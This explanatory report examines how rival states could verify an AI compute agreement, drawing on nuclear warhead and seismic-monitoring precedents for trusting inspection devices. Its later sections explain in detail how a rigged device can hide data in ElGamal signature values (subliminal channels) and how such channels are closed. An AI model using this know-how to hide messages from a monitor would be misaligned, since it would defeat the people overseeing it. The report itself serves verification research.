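# Who verifies the verifier in international AI compute inspection

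## What compute inspection is and why its instruments are themselves in doubt

Compute inspection means checking how many AI chips a party has, where they are, and what they are used for. ("Compute" is shorthand for computing power.) Its advocates envision rival states, most obviously the United States and China, using it to check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit how they develop or deploy AI. No such agreement or inspectorate exists. The AI literature consists of designs, surveys and small demonstrations, so evidence of how inspection between adversaries works in practice has to come from older cases, chiefly nuclear weapons and the seismic monitoring of nuclear tests.

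In this report, the host is the state or company whose data centre is inspected, and the inspecting party is the state or international body that checks compliance. Writers on AI usually call them the prover and the verifier, while arms control specialists call the inspecting party the monitor.

### Why chips

International AI agreements are motivated by worries about AI models, but a model is a file that a state can easily copy, move or hide. Rules about models therefore have to be enforced through something physical. Chips are suitable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors running for months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call chips "the fundamental substrate of AI development" and would rather track them than hunt for secret data centres. These are hard to find, and developers are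 learning to split a training run across several sites, so many modest data centres can do the work of a large one. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch, and an inspecting party that knows where each chip went after it left the factory has less need to search for hidden sites.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND and its collaborators, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit inspection to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, which leaves out universities and small firms. One rule they consider would require developers to test how far a powerful model widens access to weapons of mass destruction before anyone deploys it at scale. Even that rule involves chips, because a test result is meaningful only once the inspecting party has established which models, data and code the host actually ran.

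Proponents of compute inspection name several weaknesses in the case for it. Better algorithms let a developer get the same capability from fewer chips, so a threshold that catches the dangerous projects this year may miss them later. Scher and Thiergart also think that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, in which case inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. They add that if the United States kept its lead through export controls and tight security around its models, it could manage the risk by domestic law, at least for a while, without international inspection. Even a perfectly verified rule can be a bad one, and Baker and colleagues leave open which technical limits would really reduce the danger.

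### What inspectors would check

The simplest item to inspect is declared use. The host reports which chips trained a model, and with what code and data. The inspecting party checks whether the report is true and whether the model has the properties the agreement requires. One method is to rerun parts of some declared jobs on computers that both parties trust and compare the results.

A host could report truthfully on everything it declared and still run something else. To rule out undeclared use of a known data centre, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, the inspecting party verifies the register, and the host then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. As a hypothetical example, a data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If the inspecting party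 has confirmed the purpose of 6.9 million, 300,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden run on 2,000 chips for sixty days would need 2.88 million chip-hours, about ten times that monthly gap, but the same gap over ten months would add up to 3 million, which is enough. The inspecting party therefore needs a limit on the accumulated gap as well as the monthly one. Scher and Thiergart concede that, for most ways of classifying chip activity, showing that too few chip-hours remain is "non-trivial".

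That leaves hidden data centres and large, scattered collections of undeclared chips. States could start the low-tech method immediately, with inspectors visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The high-tech alternative is a chip whose location can be checked from its replies to signals from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. Neither method does much good unless somebody also secures the supply of new chips, because smuggled chips would not be on any list.

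Baker and colleagues group the means of doing all this into six layers. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and analog sensors that record quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The layers are largely independent, and they think a full version of any one could verify compliance on its own, but no full version of a technical layer exists. They expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until research advances considerably. They think the layers that rely on people could start sooner but with unclear results, since much depends on how many accomplices a cheating state has and how loyal they are.

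### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are a long way from agreeing to any of this, though the United States and China do talk about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to begin new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By 21 September they were exploring a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House also announced that both leaders would call the technology "super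 intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, but the Chinese state news agency's bulletin on the deal, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the item closest to verification, but describing tests to a rival is much less than letting the rival watch them. Even modest steps face resistance. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

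Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump spoke against global rules, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported this pledge alongside that week's new American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes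 that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The two governments also have no agreed way to check each other's compliance. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and wrote that the world lacks such tools today. They did not name specific tools. Compute inspection is an obvious candidate, and some researchers have proposed that Americans and Chinese work on it jointly, but the terms the two governments have published since May do not include inspecting data centres.

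### One tap, two suspicious parties

An inspection regime needs instruments as well as political will, and somebody has to supply them. Most designs rely on two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes and does not reveal the contents. A host can hand over a model's hash today, keep the model itself, and later show that the model under test is the same one because the hashes match. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If a meter signs each reading, a remote inspector can confirm that the reading came from the holder of that meter's key and that nobody altered it on the way.

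Hashes and digital signatures are strong tools, but they protect less than newcomers tend to assume. If a logbook is falsified before it is hashed, its hash will still be valid. A signature ties a reading to a key, so a thief who extracts the key from the meter can forge readings that pass every signature check. Scher and Thiergart identify key theft as the main security problem for chips that attest to their own location, because a cheat who has the key can make a chip appear to be anywhere.

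A network tap is a device that copies the data passing along a cable. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, so the traffic between them carries a detailed trace of the work. An analyst could compare the traffic a tap records with what the host declared. Baker and colleagues like taps partly because engineers could fit them to chips already in service. But the tap itself could be in doubt if one state builds it and installs it in a rival's data centre.

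The host has several reasons to fear the tap. The traffic that makes it useful may also reveal the model, the training data and the code, which a rival would most like to steal. The tap might copy more than the parties agreed and send out the excess in messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reports. It might contain a switch that lets its maker slow or stop the data centre during a crisis, or rigged software that reports a violation that never happened. Even if the tap did none of this, the rival would learn a good deal about how the site works.

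The inspecting party has left its instrument for years in a building that its adversary controls. The host's engineers could open the network tap, extract the signing key and install a replica. They could feed the tap a recording of a harmless job while the real traffic runs along another cable. They could study it to learn what it would miss, or break it occasionally and attribute the failures to the power supply.

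Changing who builds the tap only changes which side distrusts it. If the host builds it, the inspecting party has no reason to believe its readings. Baker and colleagues therefore specify devices that both parties have vetted, but vetting raises the same problem. Suppose the host insists on taking the tap apart before it is installed. After the host's engineers have had it for a week, the inspecting party can no longer be sure it is the same tap. If the inspecting party then examines it again with its own X-ray machine, the host must wonder about the machine and about what the visiting technicians did while the cover was off. The two could send the tap to a laboratory in a third country, but they would then have to trust the laboratory's staff and its test equipment, which was quite possibly made in one of the two rival states.

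This regress ends only where both parties accept something without checking it further, because each check relies on another instrument or person that can be doubted in the same way. Combining layers helps, since an employee may still report a host that has fooled the tap. It helps less among the technical layers, because the AI chips, the tap's processor and the computers that analyse its recordings may well come from the same few factories. The narrow supply chain that makes chips easy to count also means that one corrupted supplier could compromise several layers together.

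### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether an inspection is "trustworthy" are usually asking several questions at once. Does the device do exactly what its design specifies? Is the data genuine? Are the people loyal to the job the agreement gives them? Is the organisation that employs them fair?

The taps, the data, the inspectors and the body that employs them can each fail while the others are sound. A tap that works perfectly collects worthless data if it is on a decoy cable. Even when the taps work and the data is genuine, an inspector paid by the host can leave a discrepancy out of the report, and one working for a foreign intelligence service can steal the host's secrets without touching the tap. If the inspectors are honest, their governing board may still send them to one side's data centres every month and rarely to the other's, or withhold a finding because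 a powerful member would dislike it.

The remedies are just as separate. A signature protects a reading in transit but doesn't affect who sits on the governing board, and background checks on inspectors don't fix a corrupted chip. Some remedies conflict. The more thoroughly the host may examine a tap, the safer it can feel about having the tap on its premises, but the better it knows how to make the tap give false readings. Arms control specialists encountered this conflict decades ago, and they call the host's assurance certification and the inspecting party's assurance authentication.

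## Two opposite kinds of trust in one device

Certification and authentication have exact meanings in the literature on measuring nuclear warheads. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, defines certification as how the host gains confidence that a device is safe to use in its facility and will not reveal sensitive information outside the agreement. Authentication is how the inspecting party gains confidence that the device gives correct and complete data.

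Correctness and completeness take different work to establish. A device is correct if its readings are true and nobody has tampered with it to create a false impression of compliance. Completeness depends on whether the inspecting party has enough devices in the right places across the inspection system.

Brotz sums up device checking in one test that serves both sides. The device must have the functions the parties agreed on and no others. Suppose the parties agree that a network tap will count the bytes crossing a cable every minute and sign the count. A tap that also contains a radio transmitter fails the test because it puts the host at risk. A tap that reports a lower count whenever a certain pattern appears in the traffic also fails, but here the inspecting party is at risk. The test depends on how specific and complete the written requirements are. Specific, complete requirements forbid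 every function they leave out. If they merely call for a device that "monitors traffic", the parties could argue for years about what that includes.

### Where the two collide

Since both sides apply the same test, much of a device's design can suit them both. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, list fourteen design principles, such as simplicity, modular parts and full documentation, and find that only four matter to just one side. The two sides' needs conflict over what the device displays and who handles it last.

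In *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) advised on equipment that Russia was to build for a plutonium store at Mayak and that American inspectors would have to rely on. A screen full of numbers helps inspectors see whether an instrument is working, but it can also reveal classified data. A panel with only a red light and a green light prevents this but leaves the inspectors almost nothing to check. One compromise Geelhood and colleagues consider is a removable screen, which shows everything while the instrument measures an unclassified test source and comes off before it measures a weapon component.

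MacArthur and colleagues observe that each side will insist on being the last to inspect the device in private, but only one can be. The conflict gets worse after the device has measured something secret. The inspecting party would like to take it home and pull it apart, but the host cannot allow that because the device may retain traces of the measurement. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) therefore rules out sending a device to the inspecting party's laboratory once it has measured a sensitive item.

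Inspectors want to take devices apart because a device may contain a hidden switch, a feature that makes it work correctly in tests and give false results in use. Geelhood and colleagues describe triggers that a host could use in plain sight, including how long an operator holds down a button, the number on a bar code and the weight of a container. Inspectors who do not know the trigger could run thousands of tests without setting it off. Geelhood and colleagues therefore want complete openness about hardware and software, down to the compiler that turns the source code into a running program. They also point out that an instrument nobody can authenticate is a waste of money. Inspectors using one would still be relying on the host's word about the plutonium.

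The host wants total confidence that no secrets will leak, while the inspecting party settles for "appropriate" confidence in the readings. MacArthur and colleagues think two things keep this difference from becoming unfair. Either party can veto a design, and under a reciprocal treaty the host will later be the inspecting party, which gives it a reason not to abuse its position. Reciprocity would be a weaker restraint between states with very unequal numbers of data centres.

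### The last party alone with the device

How much work each side must do to trust a device depends on who supplied it. Sandia National Laboratories' *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017) notes that the supplier starts with more confidence in the device, and the other side has to become equally confident before anyone uses it. Brotz defines the supplier as the last party to have had sole control of the device, whoever made it or paid for it. If the host orders a standard commercial instrument and has it waiting when the inspectors arrive, the instrument counts as host-provided, because the host could have opened it.

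This definition weakens claims about neutral origin. Tolk recommends "blind buys", in which the buyer orders parts anonymously so that an adversary cannot single out the buyer's parts for tampering. This protects the buyer but not the other side, which knows only that its rival has been alone with the parts. Brotz mentions an alternative in which each party brings some of the components and they assemble the device together just before use.

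A warhead measurement takes minutes or hours, with both parties present, but a network tap in a data centre stays in place after the inspectors leave. Under the definition, even a tap that the inspecting party built and installed would become host-provided as soon as the inspectors left, unless seals, cameras or a tamper-evident casing could show whether anyone had opened it.

### From requirements to circuit board

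Brotz's method starts from the requirements, which both parties have agreed on, and extends their trust one stage at a time instead of judging the finished device all at once.

The parties check the tap's circuit board in stages, and each stage that passes becomes the reference for the next. Each party first compares the designers' schematic, a diagram of the components and their connections, with the requirements, looking for anything missing or extra. The parties then check the netlist, a file recording which pin connects to which, against the schematic. They check the layout, which fixes the position of every component and copper track, against the netlist, and the first built board against the layout. Software goes through similar stages, from requirements to source code to the compiled program.

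All of these are functional comparisons. A schematic and a netlist look nothing alike, so the checker has to work out whether they describe circuits that do the same things. An exact comparison is much easier, but it needs two objects that should be identical. Once the first board passes its functional comparison, Brotz uses it as the reference for exact comparison with every later copy. Likewise, the parties need to study the compiled program closely only once, and can then compare hashes before each use.

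Functional comparisons leave more doubt than exact ones, which leave little, and for some stages the tools do not exist yet. Brotz proposes to test a tool by having one organisation plant alterations in designs and another look for them blind. The tool's sensitivity is the share of faithful copies that it passes, and its specificity is the share of altered ones that it flags. A tool that flags 190 of 200 planted alterations has a specificity of 95%, but that figure can mislead because an adversary who has studied the tool will choose something like the ten alterations it missed.

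The method also depends on both parties taking part from the start. If one state builds the device alone, the other has to compare the finished device directly with the requirements, which Brotz considers harder and less certain. A board can also match its layout perfectly even if somebody has altered the inside of one of its chips.

### Instruments for measuring warheads

Engineers have spent decades trying to build an instrument for warhead inspections that a host would allow near classified items and whose results an inspector would trust. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that after thirty years nobody had succeeded.

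The measurement is well understood. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off gamma rays and neutrons, and the energies of the gamma rays show which isotopes are present. But the full readings would also help a rival work out the weapon's design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the secret measurement, compares it with a standard the parties agreed on beforehand, and releases only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. Some barriers check attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare the item with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A dummy containing enough of the right plutonium could pass an attribute check. A template check is harder to cheat, but the template is itself a secret that somebody has to store.

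*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes how American laboratories showed an attribute system to a Russian delegation in 2000. The visitors chose which sample the Americans would measure a second time, saw the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier, and then examined the equipment up close. The shutdown protected American secrets, but the visitors had much less reason to trust the readings. The system used five computers, and Kütt and Glaser list DOS and Windows among its software. Geelhood and colleagues thought tampering with such operating systems was practically undetectable, and wrote in 2001 that the United States still had no prototype barrier that inspectors could authenticate. American engineers had also found it hard to debug software behind a barrier.

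The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international nuclear inspectorate, worked on the same problem in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) describes how the Initiative's experts settled on three attributes. Plutonium had to be present, its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be 0.1 or less, which marks weapons-grade material, and its mass had to exceed an agreed minimum. The experts demonstrated a prototype and reported no technical obstacle to using the approach. But both governments had lost interest by then, and they disagreed about what form of plutonium each would submit.

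The experts had also left open how an inspector could know that nobody had tampered with the equipment beforehand. If the IAEA built it, the states might need eighteen months to review it. The experts preferred that the states build several copies, with the IAEA taking one away to examine while the rest stayed under seal.

Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov later completed the AVNG, an instrument that checked the same three attributes with a mass threshold of two kilograms, and demonstrated it to Russian and American observers in June 2009. According to *AVNG system demonstration*, its open mode displayed everything the detectors recorded but was only for unclassified material, while its secure mode showed only red and green lights. Observers could check the lights against the full data on a known source before they had to rely on the lights alone. This does much to solve the display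 problem, as long as the instrument cannot detect which mode it is in, a condition Geelhood and colleagues had set eight years earlier. Otherwise it could give correct results in the open mode and false ones in the secure mode.

Britain and Norway came closest to joint construction in a project they began in 2007. Each country built a prototype from a joint design to detect cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapon material that would reveal no secrets. After each measurement, the device showed a red or green light and deleted its data. According to Cliff and colleagues, inspectors could examine all its modules even after use, except the data-processing module, the one a cheating host would most want to alter.

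The partners later built a barrier for real plutonium and tried it in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in assembly code, to see which was easier to authenticate. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) calls the result a research tool and warns that using it in a real inspection would be challenging. The two governments were also friendly and had little reason to sabotage each other, so their success in working together is weak evidence that rivals could do the same.

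Their role-playing exercises may be more instructive for data centres. In December 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited a facility at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment under an imaginary treaty. The host withheld the building plans and would not discuss how it made the containers for the weapon parts. Without that information the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would hold, whether the host could fool the radiation detector, or what routes it might use to remove material. They left with no workable inspection plan, and better instruments would not have helped because they did not know enough about the site.

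Drawing on this work, Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Two states may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would notice cheating. The partners add that inspectors who get on well with their hosts may confuse trust with confidence.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (2024), by Brotz, Polack and colleagues, describes a newer design in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret measurement and the inspecting party supplies the program that runs on it. Each party also brings its own unit for displaying the result. The host does not have to worry about a transmitter hidden in a foreign circuit board, and the inspecting party knows what the program is supposed to do. The remaining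 risks are narrower. The host's hardware could fail to run the program as written, or the inspecting party's program could leak a little of the secret through the permitted answer, though a pass or fail carries at most one bit each time.

### Old processors and exposed film

Kütt and Glaser took simplicity further than anyone else. If the host owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room, Glaser told Princeton Engineering for *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light". They therefore built their barrier around the 6502, a 1970s chip that powered early home computers. Its manufacturer could hardly have planted a weakness aimed at an instrument that had not yet been designed. The chip has 4,237 transistors, against billions in a modern processor, which leaves little room for hidden functions, and enthusiasts have photographed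 and mapped its entire circuit.

The prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two added circuit boards and a standard gamma-ray detector. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at realistic rates, and sorts them by energy into twelve bins. It then computes

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays measured in bin i and Tᵢ is the number in the template. The larger the sum, the less the item resembles the template. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item, and the same source with a little caesium-137 added as the fake. In 150 measurements of each, the scores for the two were clearly separate. They set the pass mark at 100 for the demonstration and would leave the real figure to negotiators.

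The experiment shows that a very simple computer can do the arithmetic, but it did not test whether two states would accept the result. The inspecting party would still need proof that the chip is a genuine old 6502, and manufacturers still make the chip. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining it with X-ray microscopes or finding a way to confirm its age. The added boards also contain newer parts, including a high-voltage supply and a converter that turns the detector's pulses into numbers. The approach would not transfer easily to network taps, because the prototype needs about 50 millionths of a second to process one gamma ray, and a fast data-centre cable can carry tens of millions of bits in that time.

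Physicists have also tried to avoid recording the secret at all. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and some researchers have built physical versions. *ZKPs* (2020) describes the idea with photographic film. Before the inspection, the host exposes two films with the inverse image of a warhead and seals them in boxes. The parties put a reference warhead in front of one box and the item under test in front of the other, and shine radiation through both. If the item matches, its image exactly fills in the inverse image, so the inspecting party sees two uniformly grey films and learns nothing about the design.

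A cheating host could prepare one film to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspecting party randomly chooses which film goes with which object. The doctored film then has an even chance of ending up behind the real warhead, where the mismatch would show. Each independent repetition halves the host's chance of escaping detection, so after ten repetitions it is 1 in 1,024.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a working system that used neutrons and non-electronic detectors to compare objects without acquiring data about them. This removes much of the certification problem, since a device that never holds a secret cannot leak one later. However, it protects only an honest and careful host. If the host positions an item wrongly, the detectors record the difference, which may reveal part of the design.

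The inspecting party must be sure that the reference warhead is real, or the test will only confirm that two fakes are alike. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests taking a random warhead from an active-duty missile during an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site. A state is unlikely to arm its deterrent with dummies just to deceive inspectors. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that warhead verification systems often depend on specialised hardware and limited one-time measurements.

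### Drawing devices at random

The Trilateral Initiative preferred that the inspecting party take one copy of the device away and use another, and this has become the standard way to let both parties inspect it. In the version MacArthur and colleagues set out in 2012, the two sides develop the device together, and the host then certifies several identical copies. The inspecting party chooses one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more that it can take home and dismantle. The rest stay in storage under joint seal. The parties then test the chosen device together and use it. The host is therefore the last to examine that device in private, while the inspecting party can examine an identical copy for as long as it wants.

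The chance of catching a cheat follows from a short calculation. Suppose somebody has doctored a fraction p of the devices. One random draw misses the doctored ones with probability 1 − p. In a large batch every further draw has almost the same chance of missing, so k draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one doctored device is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 5% of the devices are doctored and the inspecting party dismantles 60, it has about a 95% chance of a find. Small shares are far harder to catch:

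| Share of devices doctored | Devices to dismantle for a 95% chance of a find |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In a small batch, the chance of finding a doctored device is slightly higher than the formula gives, because each clean device taken out makes the next draw more likely to hit a doctored one. With one doctored device in 100 and ten drawn, the chance is exactly 10%, while the formula gives 9.6%.

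The rule also assumes that the laboratory recognises a doctored device when it dismantles one. If it spots the alteration only half the time, the 95% chance in the example falls to about 78%. The devices in use must also stay identical to the ones in the laboratory. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (2010), warn that random selection moves the problem without solving it. The inspecting party gains time and privacy to examine a device, but it must then ensure that nobody changes either copy after the draw, including the one in the host's building.

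A cheat could also interfere with the draw. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) analysed the case in which the inspected side tampers with the set from which the inspector samples. A host could, for example, offer a clean batch for the draw and keep doctored devices elsewhere. The choice also has to be truly random. Each party can pick a long secret number, give the other a hash of it, and reveal the number only after both have received the other's hash. If the sum of the two numbers determines which devices to take, neither side can steer the choice.

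Even perfectly random sampling reassures the inspecting party more than the host. Suppose the host supplies 1,060 network taps, and the inspecting party dismantles 60 at random and decides which cables get the other 1,000. To hide a forbidden training run that uses many cables, the host would have to doctor many taps. If it doctors 5% of them, the inspecting party has about a 95% chance of detecting at least one. If it doctors only ten, the chance is still about 44%, and the undetected ones will end up on scattered cables, where they hide little.

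If the inspecting party supplies the 1,060 taps and builds a leak into just one, a host that dismantles 60 has less than a 6% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, the host would have to dismantle 1,007. Sampling works against a cheat who needs many doctored devices, but a single leaking tap on the right cable may be enough to give away valuable code, and the host cannot undo the leak. The host therefore has to examine every copy before the draw, as it does in MacArthur and colleagues' procedure, or control everything that leaves the devices once they are running.

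## Genuine data without hidden messages: the lesson of seismic monitoring

If sampling can miss a single leaking device, the host has to watch what every device sends, and the inspecting party has to make sure the host only watches. From about 1970, engineers at Sandia spent nearly two decades on this problem for a proposed ban on underground nuclear tests. Each superpower would have placed seismometers, which record ground motion, at the other's test sites and left them unattended. The host could have falsified the readings to hide a test, and the inspecting party could have used the equipment to spy.

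The seismometers were easier to protect than their data. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, the designers put the seismometers in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. The seismometers would probably detect any attempt to dig them out. Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's cryptography work, therefore assumed the sensor worked and concentrated on threats to its readings, such as forgery, alteration or the replay of old recordings.

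### Who can read and who can forge

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which the sensor and the inspecting party share a secret key. The sensor takes a 48-bit message, adds sixteen zeros and encrypts all 64 bits as one block. The inspecting party decrypts the block and accepts it only if it ends in sixteen zeros. A host without the key can only send random blocks, and one in 65,536 of those will pass.

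But the host sees only scrambled blocks, which could contain anything. If it had the key, it could read them, but it could also forge them. With a shared key, the best Simmons could offer was to give the host each key after the message had gone, and to use a new key for the next. The host could then read each message, but too late to stop it. Sending the readings unencrypted, with a short code computed from the secret key, leaves less room for a hidden message, but until the host has the key, it still cannot tell whether the extra bits are really the code.

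Digital signatures, which were new in the late 1970s, let the host read messages without being able to forge them, because the private key that signs a message is different from the public key that checks it. The host gets the public key in advance and checks each message before passing it on.

This satisfies the host and the inspecting party but not a third government that has to decide whom to believe. If the inspecting party made the key pair, it could forge evidence of a test that never happened, and a host caught cheating would certainly claim that it had. A government can also disown a signature by claiming that the official who held the key has defected, as Anderson's chapter points out. The seismic package therefore had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held the private key.

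That still leaves everyone relying on the key generator, which one side built. Simmons's 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, shows how to remove this dependence by chaining two or more authentication channels, each contributed by a different party. In a simple version, every reading passes through a signing unit from the host, one from the inspecting party and one from a third country, and counts only if all three signatures are valid. Each party needs to trust only its own unit. If the host published its own key to discredit an unwelcome reading, the other two signatures would still authenticate it.

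| Arrangement | Can the host read a message before it leaves? | Can the host forge one? | Can the inspecting party forge one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and inspecting party share a secret key | No | No | Yes |
| Inspecting party makes a key pair and gives the host the public key | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sealed sensor makes its own key pair | Yes | No | No, unless the private key leaks |
| Each party adds its own signing unit | Yes | Only if all collude | Only if all collude |

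Simmons concluded in 1988 that the technical problem was completely solved. That is fair if the sensor works and is measuring the real ground. A replayed recording also needs a separate defence, since its signature is genuine. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a later Sandia design that adds a counter that goes up with every message, so that an old message can be recognised. The device's casing destroys the private key if it detects tampering.

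### A message inside a signature

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Under the plan, as Anderson's chapter describes it, trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, and observers would be unable to tell a loaded truck from an empty one. A Soviet-built package in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign the result and send it to Moscow through an American facility. Each result was supposed to contain a single bit, missile or no missile. Ten more bits would have been enough to identify the silo, and the Soviets could then have destroyed the whole force by attacking 100 silos instead of 1,000.

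Simmons realised that the signature could carry those ten bits. He called this a subliminal channel, and it is the standard example of a hidden channel. ScienceBlogs (2018) reports that experts had already approved the protocol before Simmons saw it, and that the National Security Agency thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the plan, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

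The story is usually told as part of SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting long-range missiles, but it rests largely on Simmons's recollections. A reader told ScienceBlogs that SALT II did not require any cuts to Minuteman missiles. According to ScienceBlogs, Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the later MX, which would not change the cryptography.

In Simmons's simplest version, two private keys match the same public key. The device uses one private key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. Both keys produce valid messages, and whichever one the device uses, the host checks the message and finds the reading it expected.

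A device with more valid signatures to choose from can hide more. If it can pick any of N signatures for the same message, it can pass log₂ N hidden bits each time it signs, so a choice of 1,024 gives it 10 bits. Some widely used signature schemes allow vastly more than that. One is the ElGamal scheme, which Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, in *The Newton Channel*, use as their example. The signer picks a new random number k for each message M and computes

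r = gᵏ mod p

s = (M − x·r) / k mod (p − 1)

where p is a large prime number, g is a fixed number that is also public, and x is the private key. The signature is the pair r and s. Apart from values of k that share a factor with p − 1, any k gives a valid signature.

Suppose the package in silo 613 is rigged to reveal its position. In binary, 613 is 1001100101. The package tries one k after another until r ends in those ten digits, which takes about a thousand attempts, and then sends that signature. Moscow reads the last ten binary digits of r. The Americans see a valid signature on the right answer, and because r always looks random, they cannot tell that the package selected it.

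Each additional hidden bit doubles the number of attempts needed, so hiding 20 bits takes about a million. A slow device can instead spread the message out, hiding one bit in each of ten reports at about two attempts per report. Suppose a network tap signs a report every minute and hides ten bits in each. It would leak 14,400 bits a day, or about two-thirds of a megabyte a year. At that rate, leaking a large AI model would take far too long, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 26 minutes.

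A receiver who knows the private key x can get much more hidden data, because it can work out k from the signature, and k can carry the hidden message. In the schemes that Simmons analysed in 1985, this hides as much data as the open message contains. A device can generate its own keys to keep x from the inspecting party, but a rigged device could still leak x through the narrow channel, a few bits at a time. The inspecting party could then use the wide channel and also forge readings.

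Even the public numbers in a signature scheme need vetting, because Anderson and colleagues show that a designer can choose the prime p to give an ElGamal signature as much capacity for hidden messages as they want. In *Cryptanalysis and Protocol Failures*, Simmons uses the term protocol failure for cases like these, in which a system fails although its underlying cipher remains unbroken.

### Closing the channel

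The best defence is a deterministic signature scheme such as RSA, in which each message has exactly one valid signature, leaving no room to hide another message in it. The Sandia seismic package used RSA, and Anderson's chapter recommends it wherever hidden messages are unacceptable. The host needs only the public key to confirm that a signature is the only possible one. Programming an ElGamal device to derive the normally random value k from the message by a fixed rule would not be enough, because the host would need the private key to check that the device had followed the rule.

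Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, gives the host a more active role. The host sits between the device and the inspecting party and mixes its own random numbers into their exchange. This scrambles anything the device tried to hide, but the inspecting party can still verify that the message came from the device. A device can still signal one bit by breaking off the exchange, which the host would notice. Desmedt concedes that the version for full signatures, which third parties can check later, is less practical. Teşeleanu (2021), in *Communicating Through Subliminal-Free Signatures*, found ways to send hidden messages through two later schemes whose designers claimed to have eliminated hidden channels.

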